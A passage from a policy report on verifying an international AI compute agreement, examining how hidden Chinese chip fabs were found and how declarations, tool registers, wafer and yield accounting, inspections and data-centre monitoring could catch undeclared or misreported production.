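Company registers revealed legal owners quickly. Deng and Pan used one to connect SwaySure to the city within about three months of its registration. Land sale records are also useful because companies buy land before they build. Pengxinwei bought its land ten months before the first press report, so a routine check of industrial land sales to new chip companies might have cut the delay from 16 months to six. Neither kind of record would reveal a production line that an established company installed in a building it already owned.

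Patents show what a company's engineers are working on. SiCarrier's patent on making 5 nm chips with DUV light drew attention to the company in 2023, two years before it exhibited its tools. But a patent is weak evidence of production, because companies patent many things they never build. A secret programme could also avoid filing patents.

In an October letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) relied on press reports, Chinese web pages and journalists' visits to the sites. It presented the visits as confirming the firms' ties to Huawei, but a reporter at the gate can see little more than who is building the plant and how far the work has got. Officials can sometimes learn more through "end-use checks", which are inspections of how buyers use exported goods. In December 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) that cooperation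 had allowed it to clear 25 parties after successful checks. These checks need the host country's consent, which it is unlikely to give for a plant it wants to hide.

### Finished chips

Taking a chip apart is the best way to learn which process made it. In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights examined the Kirin 9030 processor from Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. It found that the chip was made with an improved version of SMIC's technology and represented China's most advanced domestic manufacturing so far, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). TechInsights needed only a phone to do this, not access to a fab or help from an insider.

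The method works only after the fab has made working chips and someone outside has obtained one. SMIC may have been selling 7 nm chips for about a year before outsiders identified them in July 2022. Outsiders can easily get chips from phones, which are sold by the million, but a government could keep a hidden plant's chips in its own data centres. It would be difficult to stop every chip from reaching foreigners for several years, but delaying detection by even a year or two would matter.

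Identifying a chip's manufacturer is less certain than identifying its process. If Pengxinwei received its process from SMIC, a laboratory might mistake its chips for SMIC's. The main sign of the hidden plant would then be more SMIC-type chips in circulation than SMIC's known fabs could have made. Estimates of SMIC's output differ by more than a factor of two, so only a very large surplus would be conclusive.

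### How Chinese-made tools reduce what foreigners can see

Tool sales and servicing are strong evidence only if the tools are foreign. SiCarrier's sales to a plant next door would not appear in any foreign company's accounts, and its engineers would not report to a head office in the Netherlands or Japan. According to TrendForce, the plant at Guanlan was meant to run largely on Chinese tools.

Chinese fabs use foreign tools to help develop domestic replacements. Patel and colleagues report that fabs often install a domestic machine beside a foreign one, run the same experiments on both, and use the foreign machine's results to calibrate the domestic one. Progress in replacing foreign tools varies by type. In 2024 Patel and colleagues expected AMEC, a Shanghai company, to take over much of the Chinese market for relatively mature kinds of etching tool whatever Western governments did. At the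 time, only Lam Research and Tokyo Electron made the very cold etching tools needed for advanced storage memory, and China was still importing even the easier types in huge volumes.

Lithography is the furthest behind, though it made noticeable progress between 2024 and 2026. In March 2024, Fortune described China's leading lithography company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), as a few generations behind ASML. By October 2025, SMIC was testing a 28 nm immersion machine from another Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng, according to DIGITIMES. In July 2026, fabs received the first five machines of a Chinese immersion programme. The American Enterprise Institute still put ASML's share of immersion shipments at 90 percent in spring 2026, so by volume, Chinese machines had barely begun to replace foreign ones.

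A hidden line would not need many machines, however. The example line of 5,000 wafers a month needs about five if they perform like ASML's. New Chinese machines almost certainly do not, and a line might need two or three times as many to make up for slower work and more frequent failures. A plant making 7 nm chips in quantity with only Chinese tools is therefore unlikely to have existed in 2026. A small one is quite possible by the end of the decade, and it could exist well before Chinese toolmakers take a noticeable share of ASML's market.

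Foreign machines already in China also make hidden plants harder to detect. The institute estimates that the country has several hundred immersion machines. If Chinese companies can supply everything else, a hidden plant could take the five to eight it needs from that stock without buying anything abroad. Sales records would show only where the machines first went, so someone would have to check whether they were still there.

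Outsiders would still have some visibility even if Chinese companies made all the finished tools. Those companies buy many components abroad, though a supplier of vacuum pumps would know the toolmaker's address and probably not the fab's. The US government has also identified many of the toolmakers. It blacklisted SMEE on the same day as Pengxinwei, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022). Two years later, the Bureau named Yuliangsheng among the firms that might help Huawei, ten months before the reports of its machine at SMIC. It also listed seven companies for developing lithography technology with advanced fabs. A verifier would still need to know where each tool went.

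### The plants nobody has found

All these delays come from plants that outsiders eventually found, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose ten plants broke ground in January 2022. Outsiders found six of them after an average of 20 months, and the other four were still secret in December 2026, 59 months after they began. Anyone calculating the average from the known plants would get 20 months. The true average could not be lower than:

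(6 × 20 + 4 × 59) ÷ 10 = 36 months

Nobody knows whether there are four undiscovered plants or none. If there are four, the figure could be much higher, because they might stay hidden for years.

Ecologists have a way of estimating how many fish in a lake they have not caught. They take two samples and see how many fish appear in both. The trade group's list of 2023 had five companies, and the Korean list of 2025, which DIGITIMES summarised, had seven, including all five from the earlier list. The standard formula multiplies the two sample sizes and divides by the overlap:

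5 × 7 ÷ 5 = 7 companies

The agreement between the two lists is poor evidence that they are complete. The method implies that no plants are left to find only if the two samples are independent and every plant is equally easy to find. But the Korean reporters had presumably read the earlier coverage, and a carefully hidden plant is the least likely to appear on either list.

The search also covered power-chip and memory plants that have little to do with AI processors. Searching this broadly makes it easier to find the right plant early, but a verifier would then need time to rule out the others.

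The companies' behaviour is another reason to read the delays in the table cautiously, as the low end for a plant that somebody seriously wanted to hide. To evade export controls, the companies only had to keep Huawei's name off the orders. They could still announce appointments, exhibit at trade fairs and hire Taiwanese builders. A state hiding a plant from a treaty would presumably do none of these things. It could use an existing building, staff from a trusted company and tools it already owned. These precautions would slow the plant's progress, because it could not recruit widely or call ASML when a machine broke.

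Governments can learn more than newspapers because they can intercept communications, recruit informants and demand records from toolmakers. Clarke reports that the United States was already monitoring Pengxinwei when the first article about it appeared. Washington also blacklisted SwaySure and SiCarrier five months before the press described their sites at Guanlan, although it may have known about the companies without knowing what stood there. The delays before public reports are therefore an upper limit on how long Washington took to learn the same facts. The 16 months between the Huawei reports and the listing of SwaySure and Pengxinxu do not give a closer estimate, because officials may have known about the plants all along and been slow to act.

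## Whether declarations and inspections would catch a hidden plant

The people who found the Huawei-linked plants worked from outside, using company registers, satellite images and the names on builders' safety vests. A compute agreement would let inspectors in and require the Chinese government to sign a list of sites, which other countries could challenge. How much that would help depends on what the list must include. Most published proposals focus on chips and data centres and cover the factories only briefly.

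### How the proposals treat fabs

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorizes the tools in eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Six proposals would track chip production in some form, but only three include fab inspections.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) wrote one of those three, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They want inspectors to visit fabs to establish how many chips each one makes and of what kind. Floor space and the number of lithography machines would give an upper limit on output, and inspectors could take half-finished chips off the line to check their design. They suggest using satellites and other remote sensing to find undeclared fabs. They expect inspectors to judge what a fab can make largely from its EUV machines, but this is little help at SMIC because its 7 nm plants have none. Two of the ways to cheat that they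 list fit the Huawei-linked plants closely: making chips domestically so that nothing shows up in customs data, and concealing part of what a fab can do.

Scher and Thiergart propose registering and inspecting production sites and using satellites to look for new fabs under construction. They would also keep track of people who know how to design or make advanced chips, to confirm that none is working on a secret project. They estimate that there are hundreds to thousands of such experts, including AI developers. That may be too low, since Huawei alone reportedly hired hundreds of experienced chip engineers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also includes watching for new fabs, inspections to enforce a maximum output, and satellite and electricity monitoring to check that closed fabs stay closed.

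Two other studies focus mainly on the chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws lessons from nuclear inspections for verifying AI training on thousands of specialised chips, and considers using mechanisms built into the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes following random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction and checking what the chips in known data centres are doing. It also suggests a chip that blocks forbidden work. A secret fab could leave this feature out, and the paper acknowledges that the feature would give assurance only after someone had found the fabs.

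*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest on fabs. Its draft treaty would ban large training runs, and under Article VI a technical body would monitor every plant "producing or potentially producing" AI chips, from the fabrication of logic chips and HBM through packaging to installation in a declared data centre. Production of AI chips would stop wherever monitoring was impossible. Any sale of tools for making AI chips, even within a member country, would need the consensus of a council led by the United States and China, and the council could cap annual output. The article is also meant to prevent "unmonitored supply chains", which would include undeclared fabs, but it leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not been written.

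The argument that the article would be easy to apply is weaker than the article itself. Scher and colleagues point out that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips for AI, that only ASML makes EUV machines and that two or three companies dominate HBM. They concede that China has an emerging supply chain but still consider monitoring quite feasible. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* publishes the same notes without the caveat about China. A Huawei-linked plant using DUV machines and Chinese memory would not need TSMC, EUV machines or the dominant HBM suppliers.

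Koopmanschap and Barten go further and write that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because such a fab would be too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to hold for some years. They are probably right about chips like Nvidia's newest, which need EUV. Their point is less reassuring for an agreement that limits total computing power, because large numbers of slower chips also count toward the limit. The example line of 5,000 wafers a month would add about 610,000 H100-equivalents a year, though none of its chips would be close to the frontier.

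### Correct declarations and complete ones

Nuclear inspectors check that a declaration is correct, meaning that the listed sites contain what the government says they do, and complete, meaning that no site is missing.

Under the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, governments report the amount and location of all their nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether these reports are correct by visiting the declared sites and measuring the material. To look for undeclared sites, the agency analyses its own limited information and tips from national intelligence services, then investigates places that look suspicious.

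For a long time, the International Atomic Energy Agency was much better at checking whether states' declarations were correct than whether they were complete. According to Baker, governments designed the older inspection system around declared sites, and it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system with agreements called Additional Protocols, which require states to declare some non-nuclear sites, such as those next to nuclear ones, and make it politically easier to inspect a suspect site. Baker knows of no major failure since. That is encouraging, although the record would not include a violation that went undetected.

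Baker and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI and add that a verification system is only about as good as its weakest check, because a cheating state will exploit that one. If no one searches for undeclared plants, even very thorough inspections of SMIC's declared plants will add little.

#### Tools for checking declared plants

The IAEA checks a site's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. In a fab, inspectors would look for cleanroom space missing from the drawings and for connections to other buildings, such as the enclosed bridge between two SMIC plants.

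The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for continuous monitoring. For thirteen years it let inspectors watch the gates of designated former missile factories and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to hold a missile. The method suits missiles better than chips, because a carrier of 25 wafers fits in the boot of a car. A fab would need something closer to the IAEA's present methods. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

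Accounting would cover both tools and wafers. Every blank wafer that enters a fab must end up somewhere:

blanks received = finished wafers + scrapped wafers + wafers on the line + blanks in store

Tools need a similar register that lists the serial number and location of each lithography machine. A wafer account shows only whether a declared plant's reports are accurate, but a tool register can also reveal an undeclared site, because a machine missing from its declared building must have been moved elsewhere.

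#### Access to suspect sites

Accounting at declared plants cannot replace the right to inspect undeclared buildings. Scher and colleagues propose such "challenge inspections", modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Short-notice inspections would work better against fabs than against data centres, because a state could truck away a few thousand chips overnight but would probably need weeks to dismantle a lithography line, and the cleanroom would still be there.

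Governments would have to agree on how many of these visits to allow. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. The treaty they signed that year instead left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections most. An AI agreement could leave out fabs in the same way.

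### Four ways to make a false declaration

#### An undeclared plant

Suppose China omits a working 7 nm line from its list. The evidence against the declaration would be the same kind that exposed the known plants, plus the tool register. The example line needs five to eight immersion machines, out of several hundred in the country. Suppose China declares 400 machines and eight of them are not where the register places them. The chance that inspectors find at least one missing depends on how many they check at random:

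50 machines checked: 1 − (350 ÷ 400)⁸ = 66 percent

150 machines checked: 1 − (250 ÷ 400)⁸ = 98 percent

Inspection visits would have a good chance of catching a hidden plant with modest effort, and inspectors would not need to see any manufacturing process. But this works only if the eight machines are on the register. To check that, verifiers would have to compare the register with foreign toolmakers' sales records, and no such records exist for Chinese-made machines. The owner could also claim that a missing machine had been broken up for parts, so the agreement would need to require that inspectors witness any scrapping.

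Memory and packaging provide another check. The line's dies need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the draft treaty would also place monitors at HBM plants. If those monitors could account for every stack, a hidden line would have to rely on stockpiles, smuggled stacks or ordinary memory. Ordinary memory is a serious gap because nobody could track every memory chip that goes into phones and laptops.

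A small production line might well go undetected if it were inside an existing building, used Chinese tools and ordinary memory, and drew its staff from one trusted company. Inspectors could enter it only if an informant or an intelligence service gave them the address.

#### A plant declared as mature

Suppose the plant is listed as a maker of 28 nm chips for cars. Whether inspectors may enter depends on what "potentially producing" means. If it covers every plant with an immersion machine, the list will include many plants that really do make car and appliance chips, and the fewer than 20 facilities that Scher and Thiergart count will be only some of those to inspect. If it covers only plants known to make AI chips, a false declaration is enough to keep inspectors out.

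Once inside, inspectors would look for signs of a relabelled line, such as rows of very accurate alignment tools or too many masks for one layer. Half-finished wafers would be better evidence. Wafers spend months on the line, so managers given a day's notice would have to hide thousands of them or throw away months of work. With several weeks' notice, they could empty the line and fill it with something harmless.

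Employees could also reveal the deception. One person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing chip's masks goes through several layers of approval, and that many people in the company would normally know about it. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. Speaking up would be much riskier for an engineer in Shenzhen than for one in California, and it is hard to know how many would do it.

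Inspectors would probably catch a plant that made 7 nm chips all the time. They could miss one that made them only occasionally, or that processed wafers for a neighbour and sent them back. They might also find a plant that really made car chips but kept the tools and recipes for AI chips ready. Such a plant might not break the agreement until its owner decided to switch to AI chips.

#### Extra output at a declared plant

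A state could also declare a plant truthfully as a maker of AI chips and understate how many wafers it processes. Counting machines, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, sets a ceiling, but a high one. Take a plant with ten immersion machines that reports 10,000 wafers a month. Using the American Enterprise Institute's figures of 2.4 million exposures a year per machine and 80 lithography steps per wafer, the most it could make is:

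10 × 2.4 million ÷ 80 = 300,000 wafers a year, or 25,000 a month

The ceiling would allow 15,000 undeclared wafers a month. The real number would be smaller because no plant runs its machines continuously, but inspectors could not tell how much smaller by counting machines.

Inspectors would need the plant's wafer records and would have to check them against deliveries of blank wafers, machine running hours and electricity use. False records would have to agree with all of these every month. Small errors would still be possible. If a plant starts 10,000 wafers a month and each spends three months on the line, about 30,000 are there at any time, and a 2 percent miscount could hide 600 missing wafers.

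The plant might instead report the right number of wafers but the wrong product, for example by recording AI dies as phone processors. Scher and colleagues consider AI chips easy to recognise, partly by their large HBM capacity. HBM capacity helps only after packaging, because a bare die has no memory attached. Die size is a better test at the fab. An Ascend 910C die has almost five times the area of the phone processor in the earlier yield example, and a camera above the line could show the difference.

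#### Understated yield

The simplest deception may be to report every wafer truthfully and lie about how many dies work. The number of hidden dies is:

hidden dies = wafers × dies per wafer × (true yield − declared yield)

The table assumes 80 dies per wafer and a true yield of 40 percent. The yields are illustrative because SMIC's real ones are not public.

| Declared yield | Hidden dies a year at 5,000 wafers a month | Hidden dies a year at 20,000 wafers a month |
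|---|---|---|
| 39 percent | 48,000 | 192,000 |
| 35 percent | 240,000 | 960,000 |
| 30 percent | 480,000 | 1.92 million |

If the larger plant reported a yield of 30 percent, ten percentage points too low, it could hide as many working dies as the secret line in the earlier example would make. It would not need a secret building, extra machines or unreported wafers. An error of that size would not look strange, because yields rise as engineers gain experience and vary from batch to batch.

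Checking the rejected dies would expose an inflated defect rate. A plant that reports 70 percent of its dies as defective should have those dies, or proof that it destroyed them. The draft treaty's article on data centres already applies a suitable rule to finished chips, counting a broken chip as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. If the parties extended this rule to dies, inspectors would count every die on every wafer and subtract those they had seen packaged or destroyed, so the declared yield would hardly matter.

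Even so, the plant could keep good dies, substitute bad ones from unrecorded wafers, and let inspectors watch it crush those. The parties would also have to define "defective", because a partly damaged die that fails the test for one product may work well in a slower one. Inspectors would miss this if the records showed only a pass or a fail.

### Whether the owner's name matters

Hidden ownership helped several of the plants stay off the US blacklist for years, but it would do little to undermine a treaty's list of sites. The draft treaty makes each government responsible for all large clusters of AI chips within its jurisdiction, whoever owns them. A rule for fabs could work the same way and require China to declare, say, every building that contains an immersion lithography machine.

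Catching a hidden plant through declarations and inspections depends on a threshold that inspectors can measure. If the rule covered "plants that make AI chips" or "plants controlled by Huawei", governments would again argue over purpose and ownership. The rule would also fail for a Chinese-owned plant in a country outside the agreement, where its owner might be the only link to a government that had signed.

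Knowing who owns each company still helps inspectors find plants that the list omits. An auditor who knows which companies answer to the same people can look for billions of yuan that left one of them without producing a visible building. Huawei reportedly sends teams of engineers from plant to plant, so an inspector could ask where a team had spent the past year. Orders are also easier to interpret when inspectors know who controls each plant. A hidden plant could receive its blank wafers and chemicals through a declared sister plant, and inspectors could then reconcile purchases with use only by examining the whole group.

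Ownership also matters for deciding who is to blame for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at whether the government reported it. A government should normally notice a violation on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, so it may be complicit if it stays silent. If it reports the company, the company is probably the culprit. This rule would be awkward to apply in Shenzhen, because the city owns several of the companies it would have to report.

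Searches of company records cannot reliably catch a hidden plant on their own. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) recommends that exporters search corporate filings for concealed owners and compare a buyer's stated use with its line of business. Avellar thinks such checks could later support AI agreements, but notes that the ownership search is suited to screening before a sale, not to continuing surveillance. Pengxinwei might well have passed both checks in 2021, because its filings showed a city-owned contract chipmaker, which would be expected to buy chipmaking tools.

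### Why governments might refuse

Everything so far assumes that China would let inspectors in. It would probably refuse while US export controls last, for understandable reasons. A complete list of machines would show the United States which plants to blacklist next, and the serial numbers might reveal which suppliers and shell companies had helped. An honest wafer account would disclose SMIC's yield, which is a closely guarded commercial secret and a good measure of how well the export controls are working. Some of the plants may also supply the Chinese military.

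Daley considers this a general problem, not one specific to China. Drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, Daley argues that access that reassures one side also shows it the other side's weaknesses. Better analysis can worsen the problem, because data that looks harmless today may reveal much more to a future AI system. A government that fears this will restrict access. Its rivals will then have more doubts and ask for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement can treat each remaining doubt as proof that verification is impossible.

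Daley's argument is about data centres, but it probably applies even more strongly to fabs. A verifier can check what a data centre is computing by accepting a yes or no from a trusted device. In a fab, much of the evidence that distinguishes 7 nm from 28 nm production, such as mask sets, alignment data and the route of each wafer, is also what a competitor would most like to copy.

The access would have to be mutual, which the United States and its allies might like even less. Chinese inspectors could learn more from visiting TSMC's plants in Taiwan than American inspectors could from visiting SMIC's. Taiwan's status is another difficulty, though Scher and colleagues point to a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. However, that arrangement covers nuclear sites, and TSMC's process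 secrets are worth far more to Beijing than the secrets of those sites.

The draft treaty's rule on tools would cause another dispute. Sales of tools for making AI chips would need the council's consensus, even within a member country, so the United States could keep blocking ASML's deliveries to China, and China could block deliveries to TSMC's plants in Arizona. Neither government is likely to accept that readily. But the rule would give both something to trade, and relief from export controls in return for inspections is perhaps the most plausible bargain.

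To make inspections less revealing, Daley wants "filterability", meaning that the inspected side can check exactly what information leaves the building. For a fab this could mean a camera that counts wafers and measures die size but cannot record the pattern, or a sealed meter on each lithography machine that reports only its running hours. Engineers would still have to show that such devices work even if a state is determined to cheat. States might also accept international inspectors more readily than officials from rival countries.

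Baker is fairly optimistic because of the nuclear record. Almost all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. All the strongest inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. An agreement on chips could begin with a list of fabs and a count of immersion machines, and add access to the production line later. Until inspectors had that access, relabelled plants and falsely reported yields would be hard to catch.

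### What data centres could reveal about a missed fab

AI chips have to be installed and powered to be useful, so inspectors who miss a fab may still find its chips in a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can usually find an unconcealed data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts and has large cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A data centre of 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment similar to that of a hotel or hospital, and one of 100 fits in a shipping container.

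A large hidden fab would fill many such sites. At the same rate of power use, a year's output from the example line would draw about 610 megawatts, and probably more, since Huawei's chips are likely to be less efficient than Nvidia's. In sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, it would occupy 61. If each site had a 95 percent chance of escaping notice, the chance that all 61 did would be:

0.95⁶¹ = 4 percent

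A smaller site is less likely to be detected, but the owner needs more of them. With 1,000 H100-equivalents at each of 610 sites, every site would need better than a 99.5 percent chance of escaping detection to improve much on those odds. The calculation assumes that the sites are independent, which is not quite true, because one informant could expose dozens of them and one good method of disguise could protect them all.

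Finding a single unregistered cluster of AI chips could be enough to show that the declarations were false. The draft treaty requires governments to register the AI chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, with serial numbers where available, and to update the register every 90 days. Recent Ascend chips that appeared in no register would have to come from smuggling, an undeclared stockpile or unrecorded production. Inspectors would still not know which building had made the chips, but they would have good grounds to demand access to suspected plants.

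Data-centre monitoring is much less effective against a small fab. A line of 1,000 wafers a month at a 20 percent yield would make about 61,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough for six sites. If each site again had a 95 percent chance of escaping notice, the chance that all six did would be 74 percent. Whether this matters depends on what the agreement limits. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which they calculate would take 16 H100s two years. At the same efficiency, a single hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need little more than a day. Under an agreement that only kept the two countries' total computing power roughly equal, six small sites would make little difference.

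Satellites also can't detect chips in storage, which draw no power and need no cooling. A state that planned to leave the agreement could keep a hidden fab's output in a warehouse until it was ready, and the chips would become detectable only once they were running, which might be too late.

A missed fab also weakens some of the reasoning about data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate the largest possible hidden cluster by subtracting the chips whose owners researchers can probably trace from the 20.2 million known to exist, which leaves about a million. This is sensible if the total covers every fab, but it would not include chips from a secret plant, so the hidden cluster could be larger than estimated. Koopmanschap and Barten also observe that if verifiers control all new production, they need to search for hidden data centres only once, when the agreement begins. If they missed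 a fab, they would have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasted.
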